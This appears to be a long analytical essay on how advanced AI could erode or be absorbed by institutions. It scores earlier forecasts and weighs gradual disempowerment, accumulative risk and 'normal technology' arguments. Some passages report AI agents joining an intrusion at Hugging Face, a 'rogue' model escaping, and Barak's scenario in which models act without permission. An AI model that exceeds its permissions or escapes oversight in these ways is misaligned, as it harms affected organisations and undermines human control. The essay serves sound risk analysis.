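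A deeper problem is that transaction costs are not the only reason to have a government. In the smoke example, easy bargaining gets the filter installed whoever holds the rights, but the rights determine who pays. If the neighbors have a right to clean air, the factory pays $20,000. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbors have to find at least $20 each, and each would rather let the others pay. Someone has to assign and enforce those rights. Hammond's co-author Seb Krier, who is hopeful about large-scale bargaining, discussed this problem on the economics podcast Justified Posteriors. Private judges have a similar limitation, because a loser who doesn't want to pay will usually pay only if a court and police stand behind the ruling.

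*Liberalism Forever* (2026), by Salib and Goldstein, examines whether the standard arguments for markets and democracy will hold under transformative AI. One argument for democracy, that it leads to better decisions, does not depend on bargaining being expensive. According to Forethought, Salib and Goldstein conclude that most of the arguments survive and several become stronger. If they are right, people would still have good reasons to keep democratic government even when private providers could do much of its work.

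### Scoring the forecasts for 2024 to 2027

The first period of Hammond's scenario is almost over, so we can check it against events up to December 2026. Each forecast below gets one point if it was right, half a point if partly right, and zero if wrong. The zeros could still change, since his forecasts have another year to come true.

Three forecasts are too hard to score. Hammond expected the vast majority of internet content to be synthetic. That share is hard to measure because people and AI now edit each other's drafts, and because it depends on whether one counts pages published or pages read. He expected online discussion to shift sharply to secure channels such as Signal, where outsiders cannot easily observe it. He also expected shared narratives to break down and society to feel much harder to understand, a forecast too vague to test.

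He predicted that science would start to accelerate. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is enough to count his prediction as correct, at least for mathematics.

He also predicted that news media and Hollywood would be the first to turn against AI. This was easy to predict, because Hollywood's writers and actors were already on strike, partly over AI, when the essay appeared. The New York Times sued OpenAI that December. The backlash has since spread beyond the media. The State of AI Report, an annual review, found that opposition to data centers had become a US campaign issue.

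One prediction was that open platforms would restrict access to keep out bots. arXiv's new limits on authors do restrict access, but they apply to people, many of whom write with AI, so the prediction was half right. Keeping bots out may also be getting harder. Schneier on Security (2026) mentions unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat all 48 levels of a game called "I'm Not a Robot".

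Hammond predicted that companies would use language models to automate a lot of routine work and would fit them easily into existing processes. This prediction earns half a point. Companies have adopted the models, but integration has not been easy. Pethokoukis was still urging patience in November 2026, and Hammond's paper with Bullock and Krier describes the process as often complex and time-consuming. However, Hammond had claimed only that integration would be easier than with older custom-built software.

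He expected the economic effect to resemble the downsizing wave of the late 1990s, but the evidence so far does not support this. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) reports that companies cited AI for only about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts announced in 2025, and that Sam Altman thought companies were using AI as an excuse for many of those. Intelligibberish is an anonymous website and a weak source, but better evidence also suggests that the effect has been small. A Federal Reserve paper, which Pethokoukis (2026) discusses in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, found that AI had played little if any role in the recent rise in US productivity growth.

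Hammond predicted that several "weakly agentic" AIs would leak onto the internet and infect computers with intelligent malware, reminding experts of the Morris worm, a program that spread itself across the early internet in 1988. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents have since taken part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, and in *Fasten Your Bot-belts*, Wright (2026) and Hammond discussed the escape of a "rogue" OpenAI model. But breaking into a company is different from spreading from one computer to the next. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) also treats the theft of a closed model's complete weights by an AI-led attack as yet to happen. The prediction therefore earns half a point. These incidents also make Hammond's later assumption that the biggest models will be easy to control look optimistic.

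Finally, he expected a global rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications. This prediction earns no points, because public ownership of the leading American AI companies was still only a proposal in August 2026, when Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argued for it. Governments have become more involved, though. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and its Genesis Mission, according to the Alexander Hamilton Society, is building a government AI platform for science in the national laboratories.

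That makes three and a half points out of seven, or 50%. The State of AI Report scored 57% by the same method on 69 forecasts, though these covered only the year ahead. Seven forecasts are too few for the difference to mean much, since moving one score by half a point changes the total by seven percentage points.

Hammond predicted AI's capabilities better than he predicted how the economy and governments would respond. That record is a poor test of his main argument, however, because in his scenario private bodies do not take over public functions on a large scale until the 2030s. He expected AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm the courts between 2032 and 2035, but this may happen sooner, since some American judges are already warning of it. Most people expect the rest of his scenario to happen later than he predicted, if at all. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis,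 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI experts, forecasters with strong records and the general public. About 80% of each group thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much as it did in 2026.

### Hammond's view in 2026

Hammond has continued to make the argument. In his *Ninety-five theses on AI*, which slackfeed reposted in 2025, he wrote that very rapid AI progress would probably bring state collapse or regime change even in the best cases. He called for "firmware-level" reform of the civil service, procurement and the structure of agencies. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, he discussed private alternatives to government functions, floods of AI-generated filings that could disable courts and regulators, and Estonia as a model, because software can deal with its government directly. He also asked whether 20th-century social democracy depends on 20th-century technology.

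He seems to find some of the change attractive. *the black chord* (readsfast, 2026), a blogger's account of the interview, describes his personal preference as something like techno-feudalism, in which people express preferences and choose products instead of taking part in politics. He also gave the United Arab Emirates as an example of what government might look like in a world of abundance. A listener replied that the country is probably supporting one side in Sudan's civil war, a force that by some estimates killed about 60,000 people in one city, which made the example much bleaker to him. The interviewer had also wondered about the country's guest workers, who live under very different conditions from its citizens. A rich and efficient private order could treat its customers well and still be terrible for everyone else.

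### Why the order of risks matters

Part III ends in about 2045, in a private city in California full of wealthy AI engineers. They have just trained a superintelligence on a fusion-powered computer. They know it might be dangerous, but they are proud and curious and want to turn it on. Hammond implies that no one will stop them.

He argues that earlier AI can make an existential catastrophe more likely without killing anyone. To stop the engineers, a government would need inspectors who understood the work, courts that the engineers obeyed, and enough authority to shut the computer down. In the scenario, the government has lost most of this by the time it needs it. In the formula from Sienicki and Sienicki, failing institutions would then raise P(C), the chance of a catastrophe, as well as lower Q, the chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards. Solving alignment for today's systems while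 putting off repairs to the courts would also be risky, because later systems might need new safeguards that nobody could enforce.

The argument depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. In Hammond's scenario, institutions decay for about two decades first. If AI enters a self-improvement loop within 2 to 10 years, as the AI Futures Project expects, institutions would have less time to decay, but also less time to prepare. Hammond himself said in his interview with the Center for Humane Technology that he thought AGI was quite near and that the transition would be much faster than earlier ones.

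It also assumes that healthy institutions could have stopped the engineers. In the scenario, the government's safety rules fail partly because extremely powerful computers have become common, and even a well-run agency might struggle to police those. A government that is too slow to regulate AI in 2026 may still be too slow in 2045, even if it has kept all its powers.

Still, the argument gives a practical reason to strengthen institutions before the worst dangers arrive. *Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal from April 2026, recommends building strong regulators early, with flexible powers and access to the information they would need in an emergency. It says that taxpayers would bear the cost and AI companies would face almost no burden. Hammond would add that governments should use AI themselves and give up functions that it makes obsolete, though this will be painful for the people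 who perform them. A government that did this would still benefit from working courts and tax offices if superintelligence turned out to be far off or easy to control.

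## The view that harm accumulates while output grows

A government can have short queues, plenty of money and efficient courts and still stop serving its people. Some researchers expect AI to produce governments like this, along with economies and cultures that also stop serving people. If they are right, the failures in Hammond's scenario, such as swamped courts and unpaid taxes, may never appear, and the usual statistics may look excellent.

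Other researchers worry about many smaller harms that weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock. Both processes are slow, and output can grow for years during either, so people often conflate them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats "gradual or accumulative" loss of control as a single kind of risk. But the two need different remedies. Spare capacity in the power grid, for example, would help a fragile society survive a shock but wouldn't help citizens whose government no longer needs them.

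### Why institutions have needed people

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why these systems serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that employers and governments need people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that we overlook it because every society so far has needed people's work.

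In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. People can buy things because employers need their work and pay them for it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other tasks. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, there may be few tasks left to move to. Workers could lose their jobs to AI without anyone intending that outcome. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision is slower than a rival that does not. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow labor law for workers, but not for AI. Students have less reason to train for a job that AI may soon do, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire and more reason to use AI.

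Growth can hide all this. As a made-up example, suppose people receive all of an economy's income today, their income grows by 2% a year, and the whole economy grows by 10% a year. After 30 years, people are about 80% richer but receive only about a tenth of all income. AI systems, or companies that spend almost everything on more AI, control the rest. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though virtual entertainment is abundant.

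The argument about culture is similar. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out, because it needs living people to spread it. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to most of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without healthy people to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people are still in charge, since companies usually modify their public models to prevent this.

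States have depended on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey most laws without being forced to. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. AI could do much of this work, and people might like the results at first, because crime and petty corruption could fall and public services could improve. But a government with automated police and surveillance would have much less to fear from officials and soldiers who refuse orders, or from citizens who threaten to revolt.

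### A state that lives on AI profits

Taxes are the easiest part of this argument to work through. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to profits. The government taxes wages at 40% and profits at 20%, so it collects 32 units, 24 of them from wages. Then AI triples output to 300 units, while wages fall to 30. At the same tax rates, the government now collects 66 units, but only 12 of them come from wages. An epidemic that halved wages would have cost the government more than a third of its revenue before AI, but would now cost it about 9%, as long as the AI kept running.

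The second government can afford much better hospitals, but it has less to lose by neglecting them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can use it to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI by the token (the small unit of text that models process), makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The paper exaggerates in saying that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The tax would also make governments depend more on AI revenue, which is part of the problem it is meant to solve.

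Oil states are mixed evidence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive a change in where the government gets its money. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, and no democracy has yet existed where hardly anyone's work is needed.

The shift from wages to profits could also strain public budgets before it makes governments rich. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models a much smaller shift in the European Union, where governments tax labor more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, the share of tasks that machines perform rises by 5 percentage points in private business and by half as much in public services, and output grows by 12%. If public services grow in line with what people want, the deficit widens by nearly 1% of value added, a measure close to GDP.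 If governments hold services at their present level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of value added. Services could grow by about 7% without making the deficit any worse. The problem looks manageable, but a government that manages it by taxing AI profits more heavily moves a little closer to the second government in the example.

Countries without AI companies of their own may get none of the profits. In one scenario in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a foreign company books its AI profits abroad, about 13% of output leaves the country, and the government collects no tax on it. A levy on AI revenue raised the most money in the simulation, while ordinary corporate tax raised almost nothing.

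### How one loss speeds up another

People who have lost their wages could still ask the state to support them, but the government would then have economic power over its citizens, who used to have economic power over it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting a burden, because redistribution fixes the economic problem by relying more on the state just as the state has less reason to be reliable. Similarly, a government could protect people from manipulative AI content by regulating what AI systems may publish, but that would give it more control over what citizens read.

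Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend the money on politics and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. If they persuade voters that handing decisions to AI is normal or even admirable, fewer voters will ask for limits on it.

The same connections could also help people. Voters with a healthy culture and a responsive government can regulate companies, and they often have. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and claim only that nothing in these connections favors human interests. Their argument therefore depends on something going wrong first, most likely in the economy, and getting worse faster than the other systems can correct it.

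### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this second kind to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a significant total.

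Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. Fake evidence is so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate. Governments watch everyone, household devices are easy to hack, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Each problem makes others worse. For example, when people resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and trust falls further.

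Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people riot. Governments can't coordinate a response, partly because they have crises at home and partly because people don't believe them after years of disinformation. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In a society with more trust and larger reserves, the same attack might have caused only a few terrible weeks.

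Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from the collapse of past civilizations. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Her scenario makes a convincing case for a higher chance of catastrophe, but interconnection is a better reason to expect a crisis to spread than to expect it to be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic, and connections also let countries send each other vaccines and money.

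### Barak's "hot mess"

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagined a more political version in July 2026. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) describes several ways AI could turn out very badly, including terrorism, loss of control and dictatorship. His last scenario is a "hot mess", in which many things go wrong and no single one is to blame. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved had meant to turn into four years of global conflict.

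In the sequence he sketches, many people lose their jobs and the public blames AI, fairly or not. The backlash slows the construction of data centers, so computing power runs short. AI companies save what they have for their most profitable customers, which widens the gap between those who can afford good AI and everyone else. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public, partly because it wants the computing power for itself.

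From then on, only the AI companies and the national security agencies use the best models. Rumors spread about what these models can do, and one or two models make things worse by acting in the outside world without permission. China stops releasing its models openly and begins a secret program. The mood resembles that of the race to build the hydrogen bomb. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

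Versions of some early steps have already happened, including the opposition to data centers and the break-in by OpenAI's agents. AI seems to have caused few job losses so far, but the sequence requires only that people blame AI for job losses, even if it didn't cause them.

Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will most likely be through some kind of hot mess, but he isn't predicting this particular sequence. It has about eight steps, and if each had a 70% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of all eight happening would be about 6%. Barak describes a hot mess as a catch-all category, and one could happen in many other ways. That makes his guess more plausible but less informative, because any disaster with several causes could count. He also thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. He expects AI to bring growth that could pay for a stronger safety net,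 and thinks spreading the benefits widely would make a hot mess less likely.

### Who would notice

Gradual disempowerment would probably be hard to notice, because each decision to hand something over to AI can be sensible on its own and often benefits the people who make it. Incomes may rise throughout. Accumulative harms are easier to see one at a time, but a bank regulator sees unstable markets, a privacy regulator sees surveillance, and neither may see how the two combine. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which is mainly about the effects of repeated conversations with AI, argues that harms like these get less attention than a single catastrophe because they are harder to picture.

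Barak's sequence is different because the public notices job losses, the government notices the attack, and China notices that America has hidden its best models. Their reactions cause most of the damage, so better warnings would help only if people also responded more calmly.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both assume uninterrupted progress in AI and describe a society that slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He points out that all the feedback in their scenarios makes things worse, whereas real people organize and sometimes reverse a trend. He is right that neither scenario gives successful resistance much of a role. But Barak's sequence is full of opposition and still ends in war, so resistance may not make the future safer, though it does make it harder to predict.

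### Whether aligned AI would help

Kulveit and colleagues say that making AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Such a system can replace a worker as easily as one that doesn't do what its designers intend, and probably more easily.

The researcher Tom Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that the convincing versions of the story either involve misaligned AI or leave a small group in power. He asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control if they had honest superintelligent advisers to warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned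 AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

One reply is that it matters whom the AI is aligned with. A tax agency's AI might faithfully serve the agency while the minister in charge gradually becomes a figurehead. British officials still act in the king's name, although he has almost no say in what they do. But English kings knew they were losing their power, because it took a civil war, the execution of one king, and a revolution. The example is better evidence that formal power can become empty than that this happens quietly.

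Davidson himself sketches a version he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, hundreds of companies sell AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. People let their AIs spend some of the money they make on pointless projects, and come to believe this is only fair. They prefer AIs that play down the long-term risks, and they take warnings as insults. Those who want honest AI keep some wealth, but they are a shrinking minority. The story requires AI to remain slightly misaligned for many years, which Davidson doubts, because millions of AIs could spend those years working on alignment.

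Even if he is right that a few people would stay in charge, that may be little comfort to ordinary citizens without wages or political influence.

Alignment would do less to prevent accumulative risk, because many of the harms come from AI that obeys the wrong people. Propaganda, surveillance and cyberattacks work better with reliable AI. In Barak's sequence, only the models that act without permission are clearly misaligned. The terrorists' AI does what they ask, unless its developers have managed to train it to refuse. Barak thinks technical safety work would make events less volatile and let governments use AI to oversee themselves, but that society also needs stronger cybersecurity, checks on synthetic DNA orders, and better laws against surveillance. He also worries about how much to restrict or spread access to AI.

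### Voters and owners

People will not lose the vote just because they have lost their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment partly by arguing that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Barak thinks a permanent underclass is untenable as long as democracy survives, because fear or dislike of AI unites American voters in both parties.

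The people who own AI also have power. Davidson argues that if AI earns no wages, all its income goes to them. If AIs earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, since they are easily copied. If competition doesn't do this, governments could tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

Voting rights and property are only as good as the state that enforces them, which weakens these replies. People who lose their savings today can usually still work, but those who live entirely on investments or government payments have nothing to fall back on if the law changes. Being rich at the start may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Barak himself warns that legislatures and courts are adopting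 AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check, and that AI tax agents would not leak or resign if a government sent them after its opponents.

But a slow change also gives people time. Davidson thinks we will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins and can deal with it then, with AI's help. Sienicki and Sienicki add that depending on AI does not necessarily mean losing power to it. These are good reasons to doubt that the process is inevitable, but they don't justify waiting if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people lose their means of correcting it as it goes on. Voters have the most influence while the government still needs their work and taxes.

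### Whether earlier automation is a guide

Automation has usually made people better off in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but think it happened because growing economies still needed people. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho develops a similar point in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He says that industrial machines took over manual tasks, which let people climb a "cognitive ladder" to work that required more intelligence. AI is now moving into that work too, and there may be no more demanding work left for people to move to.

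He also disputes how smoothly industrialization went. In his account, it destroyed old ways of life and brought a threat of revolution, and governments built welfare states to head it off. If he is right, the history is less reassuring than it seems, because workers got pensions and schools partly through their ability to revolt and the usefulness of their labor, and AI could remove both.

In Carvalho's worst case, people stop learning skills that AI already has, and human productivity could collapse. GDP could then shrink dramatically, which would at least show up in the statistics. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely extreme.

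The theory is compatible with rising wages for some time, so wage data from the next few years may not show who is right. In the main version of Bastani and colleagues' model, wages rise even as labor's share of income falls. In an illustration by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse shortly before AI can do every task.

### What would count as evidence

This problem is worse for stories with many causes. A market crash seems to confirm that harms are accumulating, and if markets recover, one can say that they are now more fragile. To the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it shows what to monitor. She wants separate bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do to find risks to the whole banking system. That would be useful, but it answers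 the objection only if somebody says in advance what they expect to find. They could predict, for example, that societies will take longer to recover from each successive shock of a similar size, and that failures will spread to more sectors each time. If recovery times stay the same or get shorter while AI spreads, the accumulative story becomes less likely.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking gradual disempowerment by measuring AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complex laws have become. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that such figures can be ambiguous. If AI writes all of a programmer's code, the programmer may have lost control or may simply be getting more done. The post suggests interviewing people about how they use AI to help tell these cases apart.

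In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied harm to individuals. They used AI to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude, without reading them themselves, and looked for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions they would not endorse. The most common severe problem, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users had Claude write every message in a romance, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. A few later regretted sending such messages, and "it wasn't me" was a recurring complaint.

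Two findings fit the worry that people would not notice or mind. First, users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to others, though according to Anthropic's summary of the study, they tended to rate these conversations poorly once they seemed to have acted on the advice. Second, among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

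Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both the study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the study tests a different claim. Somebody who lets Claude run their love life may have lost something important, yet their vote counts as much as before and their employer may still need them. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two claims. If teams of people and AI outperform people working alone, but their work reflects the people's values less well, the economy may drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone. The study does not show that this is happening.

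Measuring institutions directly would mean finding out who could still change a decision. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend tracking how many members of any group large enough to settle a decision are human, because no single change in its makeup may look alarming. They also want organizations to check whether they could go back to human decision-making. A tax office could try this by having its staff decide a sample of cases without AI every year. If the staff took longer each time, or could no longer explain the rules they were applying, the office would be losing its ability to go back, however quickly it was processing tax returns.

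## The view that institutions will absorb AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and governments to hand most decisions to AI once it decides faster and more cheaply than people do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt this can happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its main effects to take decades. They think its harms, such as inequality, will probably resemble those of earlier technologies. If they are right, courts and schools may have serious trouble with AI but will have time to repair the damage.

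Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology but expect it to become far more capable than it is now. They place their expectations about jobs toward the aggressive end of the range among economists who study AI. They describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

### From invention to diffusion

A better AI model changes little outside the laboratory until somebody builds a product with it and people reorganize their work around that product. Narayanan and Kapoor call these stages invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, gives legal research as an example. Training a new language model is invention, building a research tool on it is innovation, and large numbers of law firms adopting the tool is diffusion.

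Diffusion is slow partly because people need time to learn. Organizations and laws may also have to change, which requires many people to agree and may never happen. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, though everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. Narayanan gave another example in a World Bank talk. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rebuilt the factory floor around many small motors.

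AI may also speed up a part of a job that causes little of the delay. Suppose a lawsuit takes 20 months and the lawyers spend two of them drafting. AI that drafts instantly shortens the case by at most 10%, because the lawyers spend the other 18 months waiting for hearings and for the other side. Even that gain may disappear in competitive fields such as law. If both sides use AI to write longer briefs, neither gets an advantage and the judge has more to read.

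Since these limits lie outside AI systems, Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI could remove them by improving its own design. They therefore told readers not to count the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 as support for their view, or the next breakthrough as evidence against it. This advice is consistent with their view, but it means few events could soon prove them wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that a gradual impact would not show that AI is normal. Gradual disempowerment, for example, would also be slow.

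### Who stays in control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to remain in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. The control methods they have in mind include auditing, monitoring and fail-safes. They consider superintelligence, as usually defined, incoherent. In the 2025 guide they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

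That now looks too confident. OpenAI should be better at controlling AI than almost any of its customers, yet it failed to prevent its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. This one failure suggests that control is hard, though it doesn't show that control is impossible.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose control through competition, but the law can bind every firm in a market. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Malpractice liability, professional codes and rules on medical devices discourage doctors from letting the chatbot decide. A clinic gains nothing by skipping human approval if it would lose its license for doing so. The argument is weaker in advertising or software, which have fewer such rules. It also assumes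 that legislators will keep the rules if AI starts to make better decisions than doctors.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson discussed their argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed that AI was affecting the labor market slowly but thought it might quickly become dangerous, especially in cyberattacks and biology. He suggested that the danger could justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

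In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before causing harm. Their case for safety depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

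The alternative is non-proliferation, keeping a dangerous ability out of most people's hands. It has been somewhat enforceable for nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material. The main techniques are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep an ability scarce, a government would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat the effort, and the damage would be worse if society had relied on the restrictions and neglected its other defenses.

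Computer security is their best precedent. When worms began to spread across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at patching it. For years, free tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems better than attackers do. The US government did try to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

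But there was a bad period first, when, as Kapoor and Narayanan recall, 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites. They expect that AI could upset the balance again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Biology is a harder case because deaths from a pathogen can't be reversed the way a hospital can restore its files from a backup. There they look for protection in the steps an attacker must still take after getting the information, such as buying materials and using specialized equipment. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

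The proposal's main weakness is that it needs a capable state. Legislators have to fund defenses, agencies have to cooperate, and warnings have to reach thousands of small organizations. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that decades of added veto points and procedure have weakened the US government's ability to do this. They argue that the government will have to improve or it will end up taking drastic measures that cost more and work less well, but that need doesn't make improvement likely.

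### The diffusion claim in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the fact that more than a billion people now use AI does not by itself show rapid diffusion, because having access to AI is not the same as using it for something important. They note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to select them automatically, which suggests that good product design can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption very quickly.

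Hospitals better fit the view that institutions will absorb AI slowly. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Yet it has 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them.

AI companies are changing much faster. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI looked at research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and estimated that its agents, without help, completed 46% of those they received in October, up from 23% in March. The estimate covers only tasks that staff chose to hand over, so it doesn't measure AI's share of all research at OpenAI. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. AI probably spreads most easily at AI companies, because the staff build the tools themselves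 and need no regulator's permission to use them.

OpenAI's results still matter because in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. They said in a footnote that if the field did build such AI, they were more likely to be wrong about everything. OpenAI's agents can't improve themselves yet, but their success rate doubled in seven months, which makes "nowhere close" hard to defend.

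Evidence from the wider economy favors Narayanan and Kapoor. The Federal Reserve paper found little effect on productivity, and Thompson noted in the spring of 2026 that GDP growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. This is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now, but it is much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because people who expect a sudden self-improvement loop would also expect ordinary statistics until shortly before it starts.

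Ordinary statistics don't mean that institutions are coping, either. Someone with a chatbot can file a lawsuit tonight, while a court has to budget for, buy and test any tool that would help it keep up. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point about attackers, but it applies to honest litigants too. If the public adopts AI faster than an institution does, the institution's slowness adds to the strain.

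One of their predictions is easier to check. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reported a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in the spring of 2025. The prediction has held so far, though the contest wasn't only about geopolitics and the bots may well pull ahead.

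Narayanan and Kapoor used to attribute the sense that AI is arriving like a tsunami to a cognitive bias. In the guide, they accept that there is a good reason for it. People had years to get used to the internet because computers were expensive and connections slow in the 1990s. But new AI abilities reach everybody at once, and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that they should have stressed resilience against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. Their example of an unexpected harm was "AI psychosis", in which flattering chatbots seem to feed users' delusions.

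### AI beside markets and bureaucracies

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also see AI as part of a long history, but they expect it to be messy. In *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, they joke that the Singularity, the moment when technology transforms human life, began two centuries ago with the industrial revolution. They think AI might eventually matter as much as markets, bureaucracies or democracy, and for similar reasons.

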